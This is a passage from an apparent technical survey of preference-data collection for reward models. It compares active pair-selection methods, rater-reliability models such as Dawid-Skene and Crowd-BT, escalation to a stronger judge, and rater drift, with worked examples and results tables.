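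Ordinary information gain did no better than random selection on this test. Melo and colleagues note that Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving also found no benefit in 2022 with an ensemble of fully fine-tuned language models.

They attribute the failure partly to choosing labels in batches. Many pairs in the pool share a prompt, and if the ensemble is uncertain about one, it is often uncertain about the others. Information gain scores each pair separately, so all the pairs that share a prompt can enter the same batch. Only about 70% of the prompts in these batches were distinct, and some appeared more than ten times in one batch.

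BAL-PM avoids this by adding a second term to the score:

score of a pair = information gain + β × novelty of its prompt

The novelty of a prompt is log D − ψ(n + 1), up to a constant. D is the distance from the prompt to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the pool, measured in the language model's representation, so it is large for unusual prompts. The count n is the number of already selected prompts within that distance. The digamma function, ψ, grows much like a logarithm. The first selection nearby lowers the novelty by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3.

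Melo and colleagues set β to 0.01, so after they select a prompt, another pair with the same prompt needs an information gain 0.01 higher to match a pair whose prompt is equally unusual but has no selected neighbours. They update n after every selection but retrain the ensemble only once per batch, so the extra term takes little compute. For most of the experiment, BAL-PM's batches contained no repeated prompts.

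On the Reddit test set, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection. The saving was about the same with language models of 70 and 140 billion parameters. Removing either term from the score made the results worse, as did replacing information gain with predictive entropy. We would expect entropy to do worse if it uses labels on pairs that are close to known ties.

The paper also reports a saving of 68% on a second human dataset, which contains 2,284 comparisons of news article summaries. The researchers tested the same models on this dataset, but all the training labels still came from Reddit posts. The 68% therefore reflects how well the reward model transfers to another kind of text, not how many labels a developer would save when collecting comparisons of news summaries.

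In another test, 24,000 labels chosen by BAL-PM gave about the same performance as all 92,858 labels in the pool. If the 33% saving holds at that level of performance, about 36,000 randomly chosen labels would also have been enough, so selection would account for only part of the difference.

The labelling budget also excludes a validation set of 33,083 human comparisons, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training and to tune BAL-PM's settings. A developer with no labelled data would have to buy some validation labels too. They might not need many to set β, since values ten times higher or lower still worked well.

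Despite these limits, the 33% saving is the most relevant one for a developer who plans to use human raters, because the labels contain real disagreement. However, the training and test labels came from the same project, so a mistake its raters shared would count as correct in both.

### Looking for confident mistakes

Muldrew and colleagues selected labels for direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on comparisons without training a separate reward model. DPO uses the language model's own probabilities to calculate a reward for each output:

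reward = c × log(current probability / probability before fine-tuning)

The constant c controls how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. The current model wrote two outputs for each prompt. The researchers then asked GPT-4 about the pairs with the largest difference in this reward, which is the opposite of choosing near-ties.

Their reasoning is that in DPO, as in reward-model training, a label changes the model more when the model expected it less. If the predicted gap is 3, the label's weight in the update is 0.95 when GPT-4 contradicts the prediction and 0.05 when it agrees. Asking GPT-4 about pairs with large predicted gaps is therefore a way to find the model's confident mistakes, and the selected pairs included many.

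The rule works only if the model is often confidently wrong. If the model's probabilities were accurate, its prediction for a gap of 3 would be wrong only 5% of the time, and the average strength would be 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.09, compared with 0.5 for a predicted tie. Near-ties would therefore update a well-calibrated model more strongly on average.

Muldrew and colleagues tested the rule on two models with about 800 million parameters, repeating each experiment nine times. One model completed film reviews and the other summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 also judged the results, comparing the reviews with the original model's and the summaries with human-written ones.

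| Labels | Reviews, random pairs | Reviews, largest predicted gaps | Summaries, random pairs | Summaries, largest predicted gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 256 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 384 | – | – | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 512 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 768 | 0.88 | 0.90 | – | – |

The selection rule made no clear difference over the first 128 labels, because the reward is zero for every output before fine-tuning starts. On film reviews, the rule reached a win rate of 0.82 with 256 labels, and interpolating between the figures in the table suggests that random selection needed about 450. The rule reached 0.87 with 512 labels, compared with about 700 for random selection. The saving fell from about 43% to 27% as the number of labels grew.

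Human labels could reduce the benefit further. When the researchers asked GPT-4 about 50 pairs twice, it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. People often disagree more than that. A mistaken label that contradicts a confident, correct prediction changes the reward model as much as a useful correction.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a similar approach with newer language models. This method first selected prompts on which the model was uncertain, then filtered pairs by their predicted reward gap. Random selection was hard to beat at equal labelling budgets. The paper also questions how much selection can add when the current model already produces a rich set of relevant outputs. Adaptive selection did not reliably help PreferenceEKF either.

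### ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues compared nine rules for choosing a pair of answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. Thirty language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each answered every prompt. For the adaptive rules, an ensemble of 20 heads predicted each answer's score, with upper and lower limits, and learned from new labels after every 64 prompts. Qwen 3 235B rated answers from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The answer in each pair with the higher average rating became the preferred one.

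The team designed two rules to find pairs with large gaps:

- Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a set of scores at random from within the limits and picks the answer with the highest one. It then draws a second set and picks the answer with the lowest.
- DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, meaning the upper limit of one answer's score minus the lower limit of the other's.

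For the five outputs in the previous section, DeltaUCB with limits one standard deviation from each mean would compare A with E, because A could score as high as 2.3 and E as low as −2.5. DRTS would usually choose the same pair.

After collecting the labels, the team trained new reward models on each dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. They also used DPO to fine-tune language models on the same kinds of datasets and tested them on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general preference. The table shows gains over the original model and the average gap between the judge's scores for the two responses in a pair.

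| Rule | Average gap | Gain on RewardBench 2 | Average gain after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers | 3.32 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Random pairs | 0.96 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Same two models every time (DeltaQwen) | 1.63 | 0.100 | 0.137 |

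The team considers differences below 0.02 on RewardBench 2 insignificant. By this standard, DeltaUCB and DRTS did better than choosing pairs at random, and double Thompson sampling did worse. InfoMax's lead of 0.019 is just below the threshold.

The two winners, DeltaUCB and DRTS, look less impressive over repeated runs. Their average gains over five random seeds were 0.282 and 0.277, almost the same as the 0.278 for random pairs in the main results.

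Tuning may explain part of the difference. The team tried 12 combinations of settings for each adaptive rule and kept the one that scored best on RewardBench 2, the same benchmark they used to report results. Random selection had none of these settings to tune. For DRTS, the standard deviation between runs was 0.025, so the best of 12 equally good combinations would score about 0.04 above their average by luck, enough to raise a score of 0.277 to the reported 0.312. For DeltaUCB, luck would add only about 0.02, which is too little to explain its score of 0.339, so its settings may matter.

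Results on other prompt sets support a small advantage for DeltaUCB. Its lead over random pairs was 0.061 on the original prompts and 0.039, 0.023 and 0.023 on three other sets. DRTS was ahead on two of the other sets and behind on the third. One of the sets combines two of the others, so the four tests aren't independent.

The best-known claim about ActiveUltraFeedback, that it gives equal or better results with one-sixth of the labels, applies to fine-tuning. There, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed 40,000 pairs to match the full UltraFeedback dataset of about 60,000, a saving of one third. This isn't a saving over random selection, because random pairs did about as well as the original dataset (a difference of 0.017).

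The advantage in fine-tuning also depends on the algorithm. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, DRTS had an average gain of 0.181 on the full set of prompts, compared with 0.166 for random pairs. This difference is about as large as the variation between runs, but DRTS reached its best performance with fewer labels.

Needing fewer labels didn't reduce the compute used in this study. Generating the 30 answers per prompt took about 600 GPU hours. Ten models could be enough to generate the answers, because DRTS kept most of its gain, measured after DPO training, when only the five largest and five smallest models supplied them.

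### Near-ties or large gaps

In ActiveUltraFeedback, the rules designed to select pairs with a large gap in quality did best, and double Thompson sampling, whose pairs were close in quality, did worse than random selection. The information formula from the previous section, by contrast, gives near-ties the highest value when all the pairs differ equally in their features.

The theory and the results conflict less than they seem to, because some of these pairs differed more than others. An answer from a model with 671 billion parameters can differ from a tiny model's answer in accuracy, detail and clarity at once, so comparing the two may reveal more about the reward model's weights than comparing two similar answers.

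Melikidze and colleagues offer label noise as an explanation, arguing that pairs with large gaps give a clearer signal. Ordinary Bradley-Terry noise can't be the reason, because p(1 − p) already accounts for it. Careless mistakes would actually strengthen the case for near-ties. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the information about the gap in one answer changes as follows:

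| Gap | Information without careless answers | Information with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.004 |

At a gap of 4, most of the information comes from rare wins by the weaker output, and careless answers make these wins hard to trust.

Systematic errors have the opposite effect. Suppose a judge gives an extra half point to any answer with bullet points. The extra half point can decide the label when two answers are nearly equal, and a reward model trained on many such labels will learn to favour bullet points. It can't change the order when one answer is 2.8 points better. The errors in ActiveUltraFeedback were probably systematic, because the judge calculated each score directly from its output probabilities and would give nearly the same score if asked again. In a separate check, its choices agreed with human preferences only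 62.7% of the time.

This makes noise a plausible explanation, but the team didn't test it by adding or removing errors. InfoMax's results also count against it, because its reward model did at least as well as the one trained on random pairs on the original prompts, even though its average gap was only about half as large.

A lack of diversity could also explain the poor results of some rules. DeltaQwen always compares answers from the same two models, one small and one large. Its average gap was larger than that of random pairs, but its reward model gained only 0.100. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB mostly chose answers from the strongest models, so their reward models were trained on few bad answers. This, rather than gaps that were too small, may explain their poor results.

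An experiment with smaller pools of models has the same ambiguity. Limiting DRTS to the 15 largest models lowered its average gain after DPO from 0.112 to 0.017, but it reduced both the variety of answers and the size of the gaps that DRTS could find.

The clearest evidence is that the best pairs to label depend on how the labels will be used. DeltaQwen did much better than random selection for DPO but much worse for reward models. Each selection rule supplied the same labels for both uses, so label noise alone can't explain the reversal.

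DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Double Thompson sampling is designed to find the best answer, and it did select answers with high scores. Its rejected answers averaged 4.58 out of 5, so DPO training often discouraged answers nearly as good as the preferred ones. With DRTS, the rejected answers averaged 1.97. A reward model, in contrast to DPO, has to learn the whole range of scores, including the order of two good answers.

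The theory also assumes that the features stay fixed. Zhao and Jun froze the language model in their experiments and trained only a linear head, so that changing features would not affect their comparison of selection rules. Melikidze and colleagues fine-tuned the language model when they trained the final reward models. The formula can't show which pairs would help a fine-tuned model learn better features.

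To separate these explanations, researchers would need to choose near-ties and large gaps from the same mix of models, keep the variety of answers equal, and add controlled amounts of random and systematic error to the labels. They would also need to train both a reward model and a fine-tuned language model on each set, since the two may do better on different sets.

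## Estimating how reliable each rater is

The selection rules so far treat all raters as equally reliable. In practice, some raters are much more accurate than others, and a developer who knows which ones can learn more from the same answers. The standard methods for estimating reliability assume that each rater's reliability stays constant and that raters make mistakes independently.

### Weighing votes by accuracy

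Suppose three raters compare outputs A and B. One, who is right 90% of the time, picks A. The other two, who are each right 60% of the time, pick B. If A is better, the chance of getting these three answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. With equal priors, the probability that A is better is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although the majority picked B.

A weighted vote gives the same result if each answer has a weight of log(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)). The weight is 2.20 for the 90% rater and 0.41 for each of the others, so six of them could outvote the 90% rater, but five could not. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of zero. A rater who is right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so their answers are as useful as the best rater's if the developer knows to reverse them.

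### The Dawid-Skene method

Developers rarely know these accuracies in advance. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate them from the answers alone, which they designed for combining doctors' diagnoses. It has four steps:

1. Guess the right answer to every question, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the share of their answers that match the guesses.
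3. Use these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, as in the weighted vote.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. If an answer has a probability of 0.8, a rater who gave it now gets 0.8 of a point instead of a full point.

Suppose three raters compare the same 100 pairs and all agree on 50. Rater 1 disagrees with the other two on 10 pairs, rater 2 on 20 and rater 3 on 20.

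| Round | Accuracy of rater 1 | Accuracy of raters 2 and 3 | Chance that rater 1 is right when the other two disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Final | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

By the fourth round, the method chooses rater 1's answer over the majority's. It does so because raters 2 and 3 each agree with rater 1 on 70% of pairs but with each other on only 60%, which is what we would expect if rater 1 were usually right and the other two made separate mistakes. If two raters copied each other, the same reasoning would make them look reliable.

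The full method gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often they give each answer when each answer is correct. For comparisons, the matrix can reveal a rater who tends to pick the left output, because that rater is more accurate when the better output is on the left.

*A Light-Weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested Dawid-Skene on 20 datasets of answers from real crowd workers, checking the results against known correct answers. The tasks included sentiment analysis and face recognition. Dawid-Skene was right 82.7% of the time on average and majority voting 81.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). It did better than majority voting on 14 datasets and worse on six.

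The differences on single datasets were much larger. Dawid-Skene gained 12 points on one where 39 workers each labelled all 108 items. It lost 9 points on another where 461 workers gave fewer than four answers each. That task had five possible answers, so each worker's confusion matrix contained 20 unknown numbers. Too few answers can't be the only problem, because the method also lost 5 points on a dataset with thousands of answers per worker.

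Yang and colleagues got better results with a simpler method. They estimated a single accuracy for each worker as (matches + 1)/(answers + 2), so a worker who matched all three guesses would get 0.8 rather than 1. After one pass through the data, they used these estimates in a weighted vote, which averaged 83.3%, significantly better than majority voting (p = 0.002).

All these datasets averaged at least three answers per item. In a typical reward-model dataset, only one rater judges each pair, so there is no majority to start from.

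### Crowd-BT and the multiplier on the gap

The Bradley-Terry model can avoid this problem because it connects answers about different pairs. If other raters' answers imply that A scores well above B, a rater who picks B is probably less reliable, even if nobody else judged that pair.

Crowd-BT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, gives each rater k a reliability ηₖ between 0 and 1. As *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) notes, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats all workers equally and performs badly when their reliability varies. In Crowd-BT,

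P(rater k prefers A) = ηₖσ(gap) + (1 − ηₖ)σ(−gap).

A rater with η = 1 follows the Bradley-Terry model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 follows the model but reports the opposite choice. The way Christiano and colleagues allow for careless answers is equivalent to setting η to 0.95 for every rater.

Another version multiplies the gap by a number βₖ for each rater:

P(rater k prefers A) = σ(βₖ × gap).

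A multiplier of 0 means random answers, and a large one means that the rater notices even small differences in quality. The two models describe different kinds of unreliable rater, as the chances of picking the better output show:

| Gap | Ordinary Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT, η = 0.8 | Multiplier, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
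| 4 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The Crowd-BT rater is careless and gets one in five answers wrong even when the better output is obvious. The other rater is insensitive to small differences, so they struggle with close pairs but rarely miss an obvious one. The two raters' answers are almost indistinguishable on pairs with a gap of up to 2, so a developer needs some pairs with a larger gap to find out which model fits.

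To fit either model, the developer alternates between two steps, much as in Dawid-Skene. The first holds the reliabilities fixed and finds the scores that best explain the answers, and the second holds the scores fixed and finds the reliabilities that best explain them. In a reward model, the first step is ordinary training with a modified loss. For each label, the gradient on the score gap has size β times one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice. If the predicted gap is 2 and a rater picks the worse output, that size is 0.88 when β is 1 but only 0.37 when β is 0.5, so unreliable raters' mistakes change the scores less.

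With few answers per item, these estimates become unstable. Chen and colleagues therefore added an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, with a perfect rater as the judge. This pulls extreme scores towards the middle and connects items that no rater has compared.

Later work extends both ideas. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) combines Bradley-Terry scores with Dawid-Skene reliabilities to decide which comparisons to pay for. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) describes a version of the multiplier for Thurstone's model. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) puts priors on the scores and on raters' quality, and each update is still a simple formula.

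These models usually give each rater a single reliability score across all topics. Liu and colleagues consider this restrictive, since the same person may be reliable on some prompts and much less reliable on others. A separate score for each topic would be more realistic, but the developer would need enough answers from each rater on each topic to estimate it.

### What the answers can't determine

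Collecting more answers can't solve two problems with these estimates. The first is that their scale is arbitrary, because doubling every score and halving every multiplier leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Developers can therefore learn from the answers that one rater's multiplier is twice another's, but they can't tell whether the raters are reliable or the gaps between scores are large. They fix the scale by convention, for instance by setting the average multiplier to 1. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) instead normalises the scores.

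The convention doesn't change the ranking of the outputs, but it affects reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty that keeps the AI system close to its earlier behaviour, so the developer has to tune the penalty to the chosen scale.

Crowd-BT avoids this problem in principle, because a careless rater's accuracy levels off at η when the gap is large, but the ambiguity remains for close pairs. A rater with η = 0.8 picks the better output 57% of the time at a gap of 0.5, and so does a rater with η = 1 at a gap of 0.3.

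The second problem is that a crowd that is mostly wrong can produce the same data as one that is mostly right. In the Dawid-Skene example, the final accuracies were 95%, 72% and 72%, but accuracies of 5%, 28% and 28% would explain the answers equally well if every right answer were reversed. The other models also fit equally well if the developer reverses the sign of every gap and either reverses the sign of every multiplier or replaces every η with 1 − η.

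Starting from a majority vote leads the method to the solution in which most raters are right. Yang and colleagues defend the assumption that most workers are honest by noting that majority votes in their datasets were right more than 80% of the time on average. This is good evidence for tasks like theirs, but weaker evidence for questions on which most people share a misconception, because even honest raters would mostly answer those wrong.

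### Gold questions

Gold questions are questions with known answers that the developer mixes in with the others. They settle the direction by distinguishing raters who are mostly right from raters who are mostly wrong. In Dawid-Skene, the developer keeps these answers fixed in every round. Gold questions don't settle the scale of the scores in the multiplier model, because knowing that A is better than B doesn't reveal by how much. If a rater always picks A, the rater's multiplier may be large or the question may be easy.

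A few gold questions are enough to find very poor raters. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, about 5% of raters with 60% accuracy would pass and about 4% of raters with 90% accuracy would fail. Separating raters with 70% and 80% accuracy at similar error rates would take about 200 questions, from which the developer would learn nothing new about the outputs.

Gold questions also need the right difficulty. At a gap of 8, raters with multipliers of 0.5 and 1 both pick the better output at least 98% of the time, so an obvious question hardly separates them. A question about a close pair would separate them better, but its correct answer is harder to establish. When quality is partly a matter of taste, a gold question measures agreement with the person who wrote the answer key, so a careful rater with unusual preferences would look unreliable.

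Gold questions are impossible when people judge answers to their own prompts, as some chatbot users do when the service shows them two answers and asks which they prefer. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that the company can't control what users ask or require them to repeat a judgment. Their alternative is to generate the two answers with models of unequal quality. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model's answer more often than users who click at random:

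P(user picks the stronger model) = 0.5 + attentiveness × (μ − 0.5)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model. If μ is 0.98 and a user picks that model 74% of the time, the user's estimated attentiveness is 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. The formula is equivalent to Crowd-BT's, with attentiveness equal to 2η − 1, and has the same problem of scale. In Cai and Li's example, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if μ is 0.6, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 if μ is 1.

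They therefore assume for most of their analysis that μ is known and the same for all users, and they suggest that experts could estimate it from a few tens of comparisons. The assumption would fail for a user who asks only easy questions that both models answer well, because even a careful reader would then pick each model about half the time and look inattentive.

To test the method, Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each judged 50 pairs. A reward model supplied the attentive choices. They ranked the users by estimated attentiveness, dropped the bottom 20% and fine-tuned a language model with DPO on the remaining labels. Across two sets of prompts and two mixes of users, filtering raised the fine-tuned model's win rate against the original model by 1 to 6 points.

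| Models that wrote the answers | μ | Win rate, all users | Win rate, estimated attentiveness | Win rate, true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B, twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

When the same model writes both answers, as is common in RLHF, the filter gets no information about how attentive a user is. With 50 choices from a fully attentive user, the standard error of the estimated attentiveness is about 0.04 when μ is 0.98 and 0.26 when it is 0.74. So the developer has to include many pairs in which one answer is clearly better, even if the reward model would learn more from closer pairs. The simulated users followed the formula exactly, so the gains could be smaller with real users.

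### Why the most accurate rater can be less informative

Once a developer has estimated the raters' reliability, they can choose whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman et al., 2023) shows that a less accurate rater can be more informative than the most accurate one. If A is slightly better than B, a perfect rater always picks A, which shows which is better but not by how much. A rater who sometimes picks B reveals that the difference is small.

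With a multiplier β, the Fisher information about the gap in one answer is β²p(1 − p), where p = σ(β × gap).

| Multiplier | Accuracy at a gap of 1 | Information at a gap of 1 | Accuracy at a gap of 4 | Information at a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

For any gap, the most informative rater picks the better output about 92% of the time. At a gap of 4, that rater has a multiplier of about 0.6 and would judge close pairs poorly.

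This applies only when the order is already fairly clear. If the gap is equally likely to be +1 or −1, an answer from a rater with a multiplier of 1 provides 0.16 bits about its sign, and one from a rater with a multiplier of 4 provides 0.87 bits. Barnett and colleagues likewise found that higher reliability is always better when the current estimate of the gap is zero.

A rater's mistakes must also depend on the size of the gap to be informative about it. A careless rater of the Crowd-BT kind gets obvious pairs wrong almost as often as moderately difficult ones, so their mistakes reveal little about the gap. With η = 0.8 and a gap of 4, the information in an answer is 0.0007, compared with 0.026 for the rater with a multiplier of 0.5. A developer who used the wrong model could therefore send questions to careless raters and learn almost nothing.

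Barnett and colleagues tested their rule with 21 simulated raters, whose multipliers ranged from 0 to 4. The raters compared restaurants on cleanliness, spiciness and suitability for vegans. For each randomly chosen pair, the rule picked the rater whose answer would, on average, make the posterior most accurate. Over 100 questions, it learned the reward function more accurately than always asking the most reliable rater or choosing raters at random. It started with reliable raters, who quickly settle the order, and moved to less reliable ones as the sizes of the gaps became the main uncertainty. But the rule was given every rater's exact multiplier, which a developer would have to estimate.

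### Choosing the pair and the rater together

Raters also differ in price. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) poses a bandit problem in which each rater has a reliability and a cost per question. At each step, the system either pays a rater for a comparison or uses what it has learned to choose an option and earn that option's value, so it must also decide when to stop asking. When two options are nearly tied, the information from a comparison grows with the square of the rater's multiplier, so a specialist with twice a novice's multiplier is worth up to four times the novice's fee, but less on easier pairs.

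*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses conversations and raters together. It applies D-optimal design to every combination of the two, which amounts to replacing p(1 − p) in the earlier formula with β²p(1 − p). Suppose two raters, with β = 2 and β = 0.5, can each answer one question. One pair is a predicted tie and the other has a predicted gap of 4, with equal variances for the two gaps. The total information is about 1.03 if the better rater gets the tie and about 0.06 if the raters swap. Choosing the best rater for each pair separately can overload a few people, so a practical rule also needs to limit each rater's workload.

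In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) have several raters mark an AI agent's actions as right or wrong while it is learning. After each episode, their system has the raters judge the actions whose quality is most uncertain. It then alternates between re-estimating each rater's accuracy and re-estimating the best actions, as in Dawid-Skene, and combines the raters' verdicts in a weighted vote.

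This system has an advantage over a preference dataset, because the agent also receives rewards from its environment. The system gives less weight to trainers who contradict what the agent has learned from those rewards, which provides some protection when most trainers are wrong. The tests covered three simple games and a simulator of blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes. Asking about uncertain actions sped up learning in most of these tests, but Erskine and colleagues call the results preliminary, and a trained AI agent supplied the feedback in place of people.

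### Escalating uncertain pairs

It is cheaper to use an ordinary reward model for most pairs and send only the uncertain ones to a better judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a reward model on 6,766 human comparisons and used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the judge. They sent the judge pairs with high epistemic uncertainty rather than pairs with a predicted probability near 0.5, because even a strong judge can't settle a true tie.

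The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs, when the pairs sent to the judge were chosen by uncertainty and when the same number were chosen at random.

| Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs | Accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

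DeepSeek-R1 took longer to judge the uncertain pairs, so counting calls slightly overstates the advantage of choosing pairs by uncertainty. That method still did better for the same computing time. In about 540 seconds, the system could judge 24.1% of the pairs if they were chosen by uncertainty, for an accuracy of 90.6%, or 42.5% if they were chosen at random, for 89.1%. On RM-Bench, a harder benchmark, sending 44% of pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9% when they were chosen by uncertainty and to 77.1% when they were chosen at random.

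The benefit was smaller when Xu and colleagues used the system to train a language model. With about 18% of pairs escalated, the model's win rate on a test of difficult prompts was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% with random escalation and 28.1% with none. One of the random versions scored 26.5%, below the version without a judge, so differences of a point or two may be chance.

Xu and colleagues suggest sending the uncertain pairs to human raters instead and using their answers to retrain the reward model. Either way, the developer needs to know on which prompts the second judge is more accurate than the reward model. DeepSeek-R1 was far more accurate than the reward model on mathematics and code, but on RewardBench's ordinary chat prompts it scored 95.5% and the reward model scored 95.8%.

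## Raters whose judgments change over time

Dawid-Skene, Crowd-BT and the multiplier model give each rater one reliability for the whole project. But people get tired, learn the task and change their minds about what makes an answer good. If a developer collects labels over several weeks, a rater's average reliability may not describe any one of those weeks well.

### Which changes a comparison cancels

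Drift has at least five sources:

- Fatigue lowers a rater's reliability during a session, and rest restores some of it.
- Practice raises reliability, usually fastest at the start.
- A moving offset makes a rater more lenient or more severe towards every output.
- Changing criteria alter what a rater rewards, such as detail instead of accuracy.
- Turnover changes the workforce's average judgment even when no individual changes.

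To see which of these affect comparisons, suppose a rater scores an output as twice its accuracy plus its level of detail. In a clear pair, output A is 1 point better than B on both, so the gap is 3. In a trade-off pair, A is 1 point more accurate but B is 1 point more detailed, so the gap is 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives these chances that the rater picks A:

| Change in the rater | Clear pair | Trade-off pair |
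|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| More lenient | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Half as reliable | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Detail counts twice as much as accuracy | 0.95 | 0.27 |

A rater's leniency cancels in a comparison because it raises the scores of both outputs equally. It remains in ratings, but if the developer assigns outputs to days at random, subtracting each rater's daily average removes most of it, whereas subtracting the average for the whole project doesn't, because leniency changes over time.

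Lower reliability moves the choices towards an even split, but A stays ahead in both pairs. The developer needs more labels to find the right order and will underestimate the gap. New criteria are a worse problem because they reverse the order in the trade-off pair. Equal numbers of old and new answers would then make that pair look tied.

Rater turnover can look like any of these changes. If half of a team with 80% accuracy leaves and the replacements have 60% accuracy, the team's average falls to 70% although nobody has become less careful. A developer who records which rater gave each answer can distinguish turnover from fatigue.

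### Drift in image and sentiment labels

Much of the detailed evidence on drift comes from tasks other than preference judgments. In CIFAR-10H, a dataset of image labels, 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 pictures with that on the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%), nine of whom had passed the dataset's attention checks.

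Some of these falls could be luck. A worker with a constant accuracy of 95%, close to the dataset's average, would have a fall this large in fewer than 0.1% of sessions, but a worker with a constant accuracy of 80% would have one in about 3%. Harder pictures are a less likely explanation, because other workers stayed accurate on the same pictures.

The individual records also show that drift isn't always gradual. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then deteriorated sharply. Another's accuracy dropped to about 15% around the middle of the session and then recovered completely. A short lapse within one half of a session may not stand out when we compare the halves.

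These sessions were short, so they provide little evidence about raters who read long answers all day. For evidence over a longer timescale, Mou and colleagues draw on a study of 117,402 radiology reports by trainee doctors. The trainees' drafts generally matched the final reports less closely as the day went on. Agreement partly recovered around lunchtime, but this recovery became weaker towards the end of the week.

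In a much longer labelling project, three students, all native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, judged the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students' agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

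The students also gave the same label to longer runs of consecutive tweets. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the students, especially two of the three, were labelling on autopilot.

However, the mix of tweets can also lengthen runs. If labels occur in random order, the average run is 1/(1 − Σp²), where p is the share of each label. The final dataset's mix of positive, negative and neutral tweets gives an average of 1.62, well above the starting value. A batch with 60% neutral, 35% negative and 5% positive tweets would give 1.94, even if the students considered every tweet carefully. To argue that the students were labeling on autopilot, a developer would need to compare each rater's runs with those expected from the labels in the same batch.

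Agreement was also much higher when the students worked at the same time. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work together are in a similar state and interpret borderline cases similarly. But the labels were also further apart in time in the later batches, by more than 20 days on average in the last one, so other changes late in the project, such as the university deadlines the researchers point to, could explain part of the difference.

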